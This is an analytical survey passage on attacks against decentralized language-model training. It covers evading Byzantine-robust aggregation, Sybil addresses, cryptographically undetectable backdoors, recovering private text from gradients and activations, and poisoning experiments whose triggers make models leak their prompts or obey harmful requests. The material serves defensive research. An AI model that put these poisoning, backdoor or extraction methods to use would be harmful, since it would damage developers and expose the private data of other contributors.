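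Scaling protects less well when there are many weights, because it limits only the total length of an update (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and the attacker can still choose which weights to change. If honest updates change all weights by similar amounts, an attacker who changes only one weight in 10,000 can change each of those by 100 times as much. After averaging over 20 contributors, that is still five times the honest change. This could be enough for someone planting a backdoor, who wants only a small, specific change.

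### What robust rules guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that selects one update and discards the rest. If at most f of n contributors are Byzantine, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. An attacker can't get an extreme update selected, even if accomplices send the same one, because there are too few of them to fill the list of neighbours.

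The guarantee is that the selected update points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. It requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows eight attackers among 20 contributors. It also requires honest updates to be very accurate. With one attacker among 20, the true gradient must be at least 6.5 times as long as the typical error in an honest update, and with eight attackers, at least 28 times. Gradients shrink as training approaches its goal, so this condition eventually fails unless the batches grow, and reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much text.

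Rules of this kind can do harm even when everyone is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. A coordinator who uses the median will understate the update by 16 per cent in every round, however many people contribute. They note that such noise is common in language tasks, where rare examples produce unusually large gradients.

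Their alternative, centred clipping, starts from a guess v, normally the previous round's result, and limits how far each contributor can pull away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

Here xᵢ is contributor i's update and τ is the maximum pull allowed. In the example with 20 contributors, setting v = 1 and τ = 0.1 leaves all the honest updates unchanged and lets the attacker move the result by 0.1/20, or 0.005. This works as well as the median and avoids its bias.

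No rule can remove the attackers' influence completely. If δ is the fraction of Byzantine contributors and ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest updates, Karimireddy and colleagues show that the expected squared error can always reach δρ², and that it has no limit once δ exceeds one half. Centred clipping keeps the error within a constant multiple of δρ² as long as δ is at most 0.1, but the constant they prove is 4,000. With one attacker in 20, that permits an error 14 times the typical distance between honest updates. They didn't try to find the smallest constant, and the rule did far better in their experiments, but a developer couldn't use the proven figure to decide whether a run is safe.

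These limits apply to a single round, but an attacker can act over thousands of rounds. Suppose the attacker adds a push a tenth as large as the ordinary noise in an honest update. Nobody could distinguish the push from noise in any one round. Over 10,000 rounds, the pushes add up to 1,000 times one round's noise, while the noise partly cancels and adds up to only about 100 times that amount. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that such an attack can leave a permanent error under any rule that considers only the current round, including Krum and the median.

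The remedy is for each contributor to send a running average of their own gradients over past rounds instead of only the latest one. Averaging over about 100 rounds reduces honest noise roughly tenfold but does not shrink a steady push, so the push in this example would now be as large as the noise and much easier to limit. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training then converges with any rule that meets their definition of robustness.

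All of these proofs assume that honest updates are correct on average. SparseLoCo's updates aren't, because each one leaves most of the values for later rounds. The theorems can therefore help identify defenses that might protect a run like Covenant-72B, but they don't guarantee that those defenses will work.

### Honest contributors with different data

A contributor who trains on computer code sends updates unlike those of someone training on news articles. The coordinator can't tell from an unusual update whether the sender is malicious or has unusual data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this observation into a lower bound. For any training method, there are cases in which

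$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat{x})] - f^{*} \ge C\,\frac{\delta\zeta^{2}}{\mu}$$

The left side is the expected excess error, where x̂ denotes the weights that training produces, f is the average error on the honest contributors' data, f* is the lowest value f can take, and 𝔼 averages over any randomness in training. On the right, δ is again the fraction of Byzantine contributors. ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest contributor's gradient and the mean honest gradient, so it measures how much their data differ. μ is the curvature, or how sharply the error rises around its minimum, and C is a positive constant. The number of training steps doesn't appear, so longer training can't remove the error.

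A case with one weight shows why. Suppose most contributors have data that favour the value 0, and a fraction δ send updates that favour the value a. The right answer is 0 if that fraction is lying, and the average, δa, if they are honest and have unusual data. The coordinator receives identical messages in both cases, so it must choose the same value, which is at least δa/2 away from one of the two answers. If each contributor's error curve is a parabola with curvature μ, this raises the average error by at least μδ²a²/8 above its minimum. When everyone is honest, the spread of the gradients is μ²a²δ(1 − δ). Setting this equal to ζ² and substituting for a² gives an excess error of at least δζ²/(8μ), which is the bound with C = 1/8.

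An attacker can exploit this without sending updates that look false. In what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack, all the Byzantine contributors copy one honest participant, so that participant's data count several times. With five copiers among 25 contributors, a small image classifier trained with Krum fell to 37 per cent accuracy when the contributors' data differed, but stayed at 90 per cent when the data were similar. Copying is also the usual way to get paid without working, so lazy contributors could do this damage by accident.

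The bound has an exception when a model is large enough to fit every contributor's data at once. All honest gradients then shrink together as training proceeds, which makes attackers easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues think this holds in most realistic settings, but it seems doubtful for pre-training a language model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per weight, far too many to fit perfectly.

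The coordinator can also put the updates into random groups, or buckets, average each group, and apply a robust rule to the averages, which differ less from one another than the original updates do. But one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. With 20 contributors in buckets of two, three attackers could spoil three of the ten averages, doubling their share from 15 to 30 per cent. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping can't guarantee more similar averages in every round, and that attackers have their best opportunity in the rounds where it fails.

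A simpler solution is for the organiser of a shared run to give everyone a random sample of the same data. That makes ζ close to zero and the lower bound harmless. But a random sample also lets a contributor estimate the proportions of the training mixture, which is a problem if the developer wants to keep them secret. Giving each contributor a different kind of text would conceal the proportions better, but would make sabotage harder to filter out.

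### One attacker with many addresses

Every guarantee so far depends on the share of contributors who are honest, but a permissionless run can count only addresses, not the people behind them. An attacker facing 20 honest contributors needs 21 addresses for a majority, and creating them may cost almost nothing. A banned attacker can also return under a new address with no record, which makes past rounds useless as evidence. *Learning from History* (Karimireddy et al.) notes that if different contributors can be Byzantine in each round, no method can converge to the right answer. It suggests registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification, which comes close to whitelisting.

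To stay open, a run has to make each address take substantial resources to use. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) make computation the required resource. Their protocol first needs a way to catch cheats. Before each averaging round, every contributor publishes a hash of their gradient, a short fingerprint that they can't later change. An unpredictable random draw then picks some contributors as validators, and each recomputes another contributor's gradient from the same public data. If the hashes differ, everyone else repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two was wrong. With two validators among 16 contributors, a cheat sends about eight false updates on average before being caught, and the checking takes an eighth of the computing power. Centred clipping limits the damage in the meantime.

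Newcomers have to compute gradients that the others check but don't use. They become trusted after T of them have passed, and a single failure means a ban. Suppose an attacker has enough computing power for one contributor and does the work for one address with probability p and for a second address the rest of the time. The expected number of trusted addresses is

$$p^{T} + (1-p)^{T}$$

With T = 10 and an even split, this is 0.002, compared with 1 when all the power goes to one address. The attacker therefore gains nothing from extra addresses, and influence becomes proportional to computing power.

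Gorbunov and colleagues call this a heuristic. Their convergence theorems assume a fixed list of participants. The theorems for heavy-tailed noise, which is found in language tasks, also require attackers to be at most 15 per cent of the contributors who aren't validating. Attackers can save some computing by approving one another without checking, so their share of the total computing power must be somewhat less than half. A banned attacker can earn trust again, which takes roughly 105 honest steps with 20 contributors, two checks per step and T = 10.

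The protection also depends on the size of the run. Covenant-72B used perhaps 160 chips, so anyone able to rent a few more could have outweighed the honest contributors under such a scheme. Doing the same to a run with 100,000 chips would be very expensive, though a government could probably afford it.

Requiring a deposit that contributors lose if they are caught cheating would work similarly, with money as the scarce resource. It deters an attacker only if the deposit multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the attack is worth to them. Meeting that condition is easy for someone who fakes work for small payments and much harder for a competitor who wants to ruin a valuable model. Both schemes rely on detection, and a validator can detect a wrong calculation much more easily than a correct calculation on poisoned data. Verified identity has the advantage that a ban lasts and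 the victim knows whom to sue.

### Undetectable backdoors

The theorems above concern a model's overall error, which a backdoor need not affect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an untrusted company to train a model for approving loans. They prove two results, which differ in what the bank can inspect.

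The first result applies to any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a hidden check into the model. If some inconspicuous part of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, forms a valid signature for the rest, the model changes its answer. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a bank that can only query the model has practically no chance of finding any input on which the model answers differently from a clean one.

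In the second result, the bank also has the weights and the training data, but still no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The company follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, a simple method that fits a linear model to randomly chosen functions of the input. An efficient test that exposed the backdoor could also be used to solve certain problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers assume are intractable. A similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

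Neither result applies to a typical contributor to a shared run. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the whole model or chooses the random numbers, whereas a contributor sends one update among many and the organiser can choose the random numbers for everybody. The second result also doesn't extend to large language models. The theorems don't show that the backdoors found in practice are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors made by poisoning data to be detectable, because such data tend to leave statistical traces.

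*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes part of this expectation precise. Suppose an attacker teaches a model a secret trigger condition only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can then learn the condition by running the same training procedure, so the attacker cannot install a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theorem.

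But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko doesn't show how to get them. The proof also excludes attackers who write to the weights directly. This matters for data parallelism, where contributors send changes to the weights. Under a plain average, a single contributor could replace the whole model with one prepared in advance, which could include a signature check if the model has room for it. Robust rules would make this much slower, but the theorems don't establish whether they would prevent it. Outsourced rollouts, where contributors send only answers and scores, are closer to Kaneko's setting.

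### Checking updates and hiding them

Gorbunov and colleagues' validators can recompute a gradient only because everyone has the data. If several hospitals train a model together without sharing their patients' records, nobody else can check a hospital's update this way. The hospitals may also want to hide their updates, which can reveal something about the records.

Secure aggregation, as *CQSA* (2026) defines it, lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates while each individual one stays hidden. In a common version, every pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts. Each update looks random on its own, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. In the earlier example, the coordinator would see a total of −100 and could tell that something was wrong, but not who had sent −119. A median or Krum needs the individual values,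 which secure aggregation hides. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), it is still unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation, which is designed for sums.

Contributors could instead add enough noise to their own updates to conceal any individual record, a method called local differential privacy. But noise makes honest updates differ more, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. Doubling the distance between honest updates quadruples the unavoidable squared error δρ². *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves a lower bound on the error of any method that is both private in this sense and robust.

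Recent theorems narrow the conflict between confidentiality and resistance to poisoning by changing whom the contributors must trust. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) combine a little independent noise with larger noise that cancels between pairs of contributors. The coordinator then gives less weight to updates that lie far out in the direction where the updates vary most. They prove that with few attackers this is almost as accurate as trusting the coordinator completely, even if the attackers share their secrets with the coordinator. Their experiments used small image datasets. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) divides the coordinator's job between two servers and proves that, if the two don't collude, neither learns more about the gradients than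 the protocol deliberately reveals. *FORTA* (2025) proves a version of Krum's guarantee for a server that works with noisy substitutes for the updates.

*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes an approximate median without revealing anyone's value. Small committees of contributors count, under encryption-like protection, how many values lie below a chosen number. They add some noise to the count, then move the number up or down and count again, halving the range each time. Touat and colleagues proved this secure if fewer than a quarter of the participants are Byzantine, and tested it with up to a million participants. But finding one weight's median to one part in 256 takes eight counts, so a model the size of Covenant-72B would need 576 billion counts per round. The guarantee also assumes that the attackers are fixed before the protocol starts, and it doesn't stop an attacker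 from registering many times.

A frontier developer would face less of this conflict than the hospitals. It owns the data, so it can recompute a random sample of updates on its own machines, and it does not need to hide the updates from itself. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) offers a proof that the updates were combined properly, if contributors wanted one. The proof reveals no individual update to the public, although the coordinator still sees them all. However, secure aggregation and its robust variants protect only the updates contributors send, so they would not protect the developer's secrets, which are in what contributors receive.

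## Experiments on recovering data and recipes from a training run

Ordinary data-parallel training gives contributors much of what a developer would want to hide. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different participants who held Covenant-72B's weights over the run. A contributor who took part in all 90 rounds of the annealing phase would also have trained on about 1.06 billion tokens, or 7.5 per cent of the 14.2-billion-token mixture. Fourteen such contributors could have reassembled nearly all of the mixture by pooling their shares, if the shares didn't overlap.

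A contributor needs an attack to recover anything it does not receive, such as other people's data, the text behind a set of activations, or the data and rewards used to train a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Experiments have recovered some of these almost perfectly, but mostly with small models or very small batches.

### Gradients

Most research on recovering data from gradients concerns federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals keep their own records and send only updates. This protects the records only if nobody can reconstruct them from the updates. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can sometimes do this, using a technique now called gradient inversion.

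Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, describe the method as an optimisation problem. The attacker has the weights θ and can therefore compute the gradient that any guessed batch B would produce. Starting from a random guess, the attacker keeps adjusting it until its gradient resembles the one that the victim computed from the private batch B*:

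$$\hat{B} = \arg\min_{B}\; D\big(\nabla_\theta L(B),\, \nabla_\theta L(B^{*})\big)$$

Here L is the error and D measures the distance between two gradients. If only one batch could have produced the victim's gradient, a perfect match reveals the data.

This works well for images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly lighter or darker and see whether the match improves. Text is harder, since no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Attackers instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, and then replace each result with the nearest real token. They often find the right words in the wrong order. *DAGER* (2024) reports that the best earlier method recovered 73 per cent of the words when GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, processed one short sentence at a time, and 9 per cent when it processed eight together.

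*DAGER* introduced a method that recovers text exactly, by exploiting a property of the gradient instead of searching for a match. For a weight matrix W in the first layer, the gradient is

$$\nabla_W L = X^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

where the rows of X are the embeddings of the tokens in the batch and Y is the matrix's output. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of those embeddings. Suppose each embedding had only three numbers and the batch contained two tokens. All the columns would lie in the plane through the two embeddings, and the embedding of any other token would almost certainly lie outside it. The attacker could check the whole vocabulary against the plane and find the two tokens. With three or more tokens, the columns would normally fill the whole space, so every token would pass and the check would reveal nothing.

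In a real model, the batch must contain fewer tokens than the model's width, which is the length of an embedding, so wider models are easier to attack. Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights has a width of 4,096, and *DAGER* recovered almost every word from batches of 128 short sentences. GPT-2 has a width of 768, and its recovery rate on sentences from film reviews fell from 98 per cent with a batch of 32 to under 3 per cent with a batch of 64. *DAGER* describes the decline beyond the limit as gradual, but this drop is very steep for one doubling of the batch.

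Feng and colleagues studied conditions closer to ordinary practice. They took BERT, an early Google language model with 110 million weights, and fine-tuned it, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset. They kept the embeddings fixed and left on dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Both choices make inversion harder. Their method also estimates which parts dropout disabled, and it has no sharp limit on batch size.

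| Experiment | Model | Sentences in the batch | Word overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 | 32 | 98 to 100% |
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 | 128 | 0 to 30% |
| *DAGER* | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 128 | 98 to 99.7% |
| *DAGER* | Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 1 | Over 99% |
| Feng and colleagues | BERT, 110 million weights | 1 | 88% |
| Feng and colleagues | BERT, 110 million weights | 32 | 55% |
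| Feng and colleagues | BERT, 110 million weights | 128 | 40% |

The last row makes the privacy loss look worse than it is. The sentences were typically five to nine words long, and at a batch size of 128 the overlap in pairs of adjacent words was only 14 per cent. The attacker recovers words that occurred in the batch, but they are so jumbled that little of the sentences' meaning survives.

Contributors to shared runs send pseudo-gradients after many steps of training, but this alone does little to protect the text. *DAGER* tested its attack on GPT-2 trained on 16 sentences, in batches of four, for ten passes over the data. The attack still recovered 95 per cent of the words after these 40 local steps, and 96 per cent after 80. Raising the learning rate fivefold for the 40 steps reduced recovery to 84 per cent. However, the test reused the same 16 sentences throughout. Contributors to Covenant-72B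 trained on new text at each of their 30 steps, so each update drew on 30 times as many tokens as a single step would.

The number of tokens rules out exact recovery there. One local step used 393,216 tokens, 48 times the model's width of 8,192, and a full round used 1,440 times the width. *DAGER*'s method would fail with any amount of computing power, because its vocabulary check would let every token through.

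Compressing a gradient does not reliably protect the data behind it. When Feng and colleagues discarded 99 per cent of the gradient's values, they still recovered 86 per cent of the words in a single sentence, compared with 88 per cent from the full gradient. An older method, which had recovered 76 per cent from the full gradient, recovered nothing from the compressed one. Covenant-72B's contributors sent about 1.6 per cent of the values, so leaving out the rest would not by itself have hidden a short sentence. The contributors also rounded the values to two bits and added remainders from earlier rounds, which Feng and colleagues didn't test. Compression would probably weaken *DAGER*'s method more, because the gradient's columns are no longer sums of embeddings once most of their entries are missing.

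These results make it very unlikely that a contributor to a run like Covenant-72B could reconstruct another contributor's text from an update. Contributors would also have little reason to try, because the organiser gives everyone text from the same mixture. Gradient inversion is a real danger to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few patient records, but it poses little risk to a developer who distributes its own data in large batches.

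### Activations

Large batches give no such protection in pipeline parallelism. A gradient combines the effects of all the tokens in a batch, but a contributor in the middle of a pipeline receives a separate list of numbers for every token.

*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* tested how much text those numbers reveal. Its experiments fine-tuned GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and versions of Bloom (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on private data. Each model was split into six stages, with a curious contributor at the third. This attacker ran public text through a downloaded copy of the original model, recorded the activations, and trained a second model to turn activations back into text.

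Word overlap between the recovered text and the private text was 80 to 98 per cent, depending on the model and dataset. On the hardest dataset, which consisted of invented personal records, the attack recovered 42 to 62 per cent of the email addresses exactly, 16 to 42 per cent of the phone numbers, and at least 95 per cent of the birthdays. It did worst on long random strings such as Bitcoin addresses, recovering at most 22 per cent. Larger models were not clearly better protected, at least between 355 million and 7 billion weights.

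The attack depends on the public copy, whose activations for a given text are nearly the same as those of the model in training because fine-tuning hardly changes the early layers. The attacker's second model also had to have the same architecture as the victim's. When the researchers used a different architecture, the second model's perplexity on the private text (roughly, the number of tokens that remained plausible at each position) rose from 2–17 to 25–7,400. A frontier developer that trains a new model from scratch, or fine-tunes one it has never released, gives the attacker no public copy.

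An attacker who has the real weights needs no second model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never produce the same activations. The distance between the activations for two given texts is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with zero volume. The researchers constructed weights for which the distance isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. Random starting weights have no chance of falling in the zero-volume set, and the researchers showed that ordinary gradient steps cannot move the weights into it.

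The proof covers plain gradient descent, but Covenant-72B, like most large models, was trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. Experiments suggest that the result still holds in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts on six existing models and found no two with the same activations.

They also recovered text this way, one token at a time, by finding the token that reproduces the observed numbers. On GPT-2, they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking an average of 28 seconds each. On Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, even after rounding the weights to four bits.

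Perfect recovery is slow, however. Recovering a prompt from Llama 3.1 took about nine minutes on one chip. At that speed, a sequence of 2,048 tokens would take 31 hours, and the 192 sequences in one of Covenant-72B's local steps would take about 250 days. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats efficiency as the remaining difficulty, since only one input matches the activations. An attacker looking for a few valuable documents could tolerate the delay, but the method is too slow to copy a whole training set.

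The method also requires all the layers between the text and the attacker's stage. A contributor who keeps rejoining under new names may collect most of a pipeline's stages, but each would come from a different round, and the recovery works only if errors are small. If the developer computes the first stage on its own machines, as Dolatabadi and colleagues assume, outsiders never get all the layers they need. This would protect the developer fairly well against both attacks while training a new model, but poorly against the first attack while fine-tuning a public one.

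### Checkpoints

Contributors who generate rollouts receive the weights but none of the pre-training data. The weights were trained on that data, so in principle they contain information about it.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find a substitute for a fine-tuning dataset using only the weights before and after fine-tuning and general knowledge of the training method. They computed how each of many public texts would change the original weights, then selected a set whose combined effect came as close as possible to the direction from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones.

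To test the selection, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on it. The table shows the accuracy of a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights on three classification tasks. The public texts came from Wikipedia, and the fine-tuned model labeled them.

| Task | Random public texts | Selected public texts | The real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 classes | 66% | 80% | 88% |
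| Encyclopaedia entries, 14 classes | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selection closed 64 per cent of the gap between random and real data for news, 41 per cent for encyclopaedia entries and 33 per cent for film reviews. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on web documents, selected texts gave a perplexity of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random texts and 2.0 for the real data.

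These results are good for an attacker who wants the benefit of the data, but they don't amount to recovering it. On Morris and colleagues' measure of similarity, the texts selected for the Llama model were hardly closer to the real data than random ones (a distance of 1.329 compared with 1.331). The datasets also had only 10,000 examples each, whereas Covenant-72B's pre-training used over a trillion tokens.

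Morris and colleagues had only the starting and final checkpoints, so they had to create intermediate ones by interpolating linearly between the two. Contributors to a shared run have an advantage because they can collect real intermediate checkpoints. A contributor who stayed with Covenant-72B throughout would have had more than 6,000.

A rival may care less about individual texts than about the proportions of the data mixture. Contributors who receive random shards can estimate these proportions by counting, and over all 90 annealing rounds the margin of error for a 27 per cent share shrinks from about one percentage point to about 0.1. They would also notice immediately when the developer changed the mixture, and so learn the schedule as well as the recipe.

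Someone who receives only weights or updates would have to infer the proportions of the data mixture. Covenant-72B's test for copied work is indirect evidence that this is possible. The test compares an update's effect on assigned data with its effect on other data, which can work only if the update carries some trace of the text used to produce it. Any contributor could download the individual updates and run a similar check with samples of code, mathematics and web text. The trace is evidently noisy, because Lidin and colleagues combined scores from many rounds to get a stable ranking. It is unknown how accurately the trace would reveal a mixture.

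Reward design is the part of the recipe that determines which answers reinforcement learning encourages. INTELLECT-2's contributors ran the scoring program themselves, so they had the rewards without having to infer them. A developer could avoid this by collecting only the answers and scoring them on its own machines, but the weights might still reveal the rewards.

Suppose training maximises the reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, where the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gives an answer before and after training, then at the exact optimum any two answers to the same prompt satisfy

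$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right]$$

A contributor with both checkpoints can compute everything on the right except β, which is enough to rank the answers by reward. The ranking would be rough because real training stops well short of the optimum. It would reveal which answers the developer prefers, but not the program that scores them. Morris and colleagues' experiments covered only data, so recovering rewards this way remains theoretical.

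### Secrets in other contributors' data

The attacks described so far are passive, but a contributor can also change the model so that it reveals more. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) showed that an attacker can make a model memorise private records that the attacker has never had access to, including records the model has not yet trained on when the poisoning begins. Afterwards the attacker only has to query the finished model.

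In the version closest to a shared run, ten participants trained a model together and one of them was malicious. The others' data contained 100 planted secrets, such as invented social security and credit card numbers. The researchers counted a secret as strongly exposed if the model gave it a probability above one half when prompted with the right context, so that two attempts would usually reveal it. The attack raised the share of strongly exposed secrets from 0–7 per cent to 83–100 per cent across nine models with between 82 million and 13 billion weights. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed, so routine testing would not have raised suspicion.

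This result means that keeping confidential records on trusted machines isn't enough to protect them if untrusted contributors can influence the same model. In a second version, where the attacker could supply training data but not control the training itself, Al Mamun and colleagues report exposure of up to 86 per cent.

The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The attacker had to know the format of the records in advance, so could extract a number from a standard form but not an unknown document. The main experiments combined the updates with a plain weighted average. In the three Llama models, which were the largest, participants trained only a small set of added weights. The honest participants also went over their data ten times in each of 80 rounds, so they trained on every secret 800 times. Pre-training typically uses most text only once or a few times, and the attack may work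 much less well on a record that appears only once.

The next table separates what contributors receive directly from what attackers have inferred, with the largest model in each case.

| What is exposed | Received without an attack | Inferred by an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 72 billion weights (Covenant-72B) | No attack needed |
| Exact text | A contributor's own shards, at 72 billion weights | From gradients: one sentence at 70 billion, 128 short sentences at 7 billion. From activations: 8 billion. Planted secrets: 13 billion |
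| Data proportions | By counting, at 72 billion weights | Not tested directly. Useful substitutes for fine-tuning data at 3 billion |
| Reward design | The scoring program, at 32 billion weights (INTELLECT-2) | Not tested |

Nearly all the exposures at the largest scale are in the middle column. The one exception is a recovery from a model with 70 billion weights, but the batch was a single sentence, which is smaller than any pre-training run would use.

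### The value of a data recipe

*Permissionless Scaling* raises the worry that a company would lose an advantage by sharing its annealing mixture. The size of that loss depends on how much the mixture improves the model and how easily a rival could find something equally good.

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B immediately before and after annealing. All the scores are percentages of correct answers.

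| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 62.5 | 67.1 | +4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.4 | 56.8 | +0.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.7 | 75.9 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 81.2 | 80.9 | −0.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.4 | 44.0 | −0.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 82.2 | 81.6 | −0.6 |
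| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 81.4 | 80.6 | −0.8 |

The gain on MMLU is far too large to be chance, since the benchmark has about 14,000 questions and a random error of roughly 0.4 points. It is also impressive for a phase that used only 1.3 per cent of the training tokens. Before annealing, Covenant-72B scored below two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, LLM360's K2 (65.5) and Llama 2 (65.6). Afterwards it scored above both, although Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text. But its average score on the other six benchmarks fell by a quarter of a point.

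Even the MMLU gain may not be due entirely to the mixture. The learning rate fell rapidly during the same phase, which often improves a model whatever data it is trained on. Lidin and colleagues don't report repeating the phase with ordinary web text, which would have separated the two effects. The 4.6-point gain is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what the mixture contributed to MMLU. It also doesn't measure how well the phase prepared the model for later fine-tuning, which was one of the phase's purposes.

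On narrow tasks, the choice of data can matter much more. In the news experiment by Morris and colleagues, training on the real data scored 22 points higher than training on random public text. An attacker with the two checkpoints could gain 14 of those points using only public data.

A rival could also search for a good mixture independently. Each attempt at annealing Covenant-72B would use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original pre-training, so ten attempts from the same checkpoint would use 13 per cent. Trying mixtures on a smaller model first would use even less. If ten attempts are enough, learning the proportions from a leak saves a rival at most about an eighth of the computing needed for one training run. The text itself could be worth considerably more if the company had paid experts to write it or had collected it from its own users, because a rival could not reproduce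 it by testing mixtures.

A rival who obtains the weights avoids the whole cost of the run and of any failed attempts before it. The weights lose value as better models appear, whereas a rival can reuse a good recipe for the next model. For a frontier developer considering data parallelism with strangers, the weights are still the larger immediate loss.

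## Experiments on poisoning by contributors

Unlike copying the weights, poisoning a training run can damage the model itself. Sabotage raises the model's error on ordinary text, so researchers measure it by how much accuracy the model loses. A backdoor may leave that error unchanged, so they instead measure its success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

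Mild sabotage can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an operator whose model scores 80 per cent may never learn that it could have scored 85. The danger is smaller in pre-training a language model, because developers can predict the loss fairly well from smaller runs, but they can't make such a prediction for a behaviour they don't know to look for.

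### Poisoned text

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

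The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. A likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

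However, gibberish is very simple to teach, and the pre-training experiments stopped before the stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-weight model's output from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested what survives those later stages. They pre-trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example answers and gave them clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Four attacks had different aims:

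- After a trigger, the model writes gibberish.
- After a trigger, it repeats the private instructions in its prompt.
- After a trigger, it complies with harmful requests.
- With no trigger at all, it favours a chosen product or a false fact.

All the attacks except the third had a measurable effect on the finished assistants. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts, and it persisted when the poison was only 0.001 per cent of the data. Safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on about a twentieth of the usual data, weren't capable enough to learn it properly.

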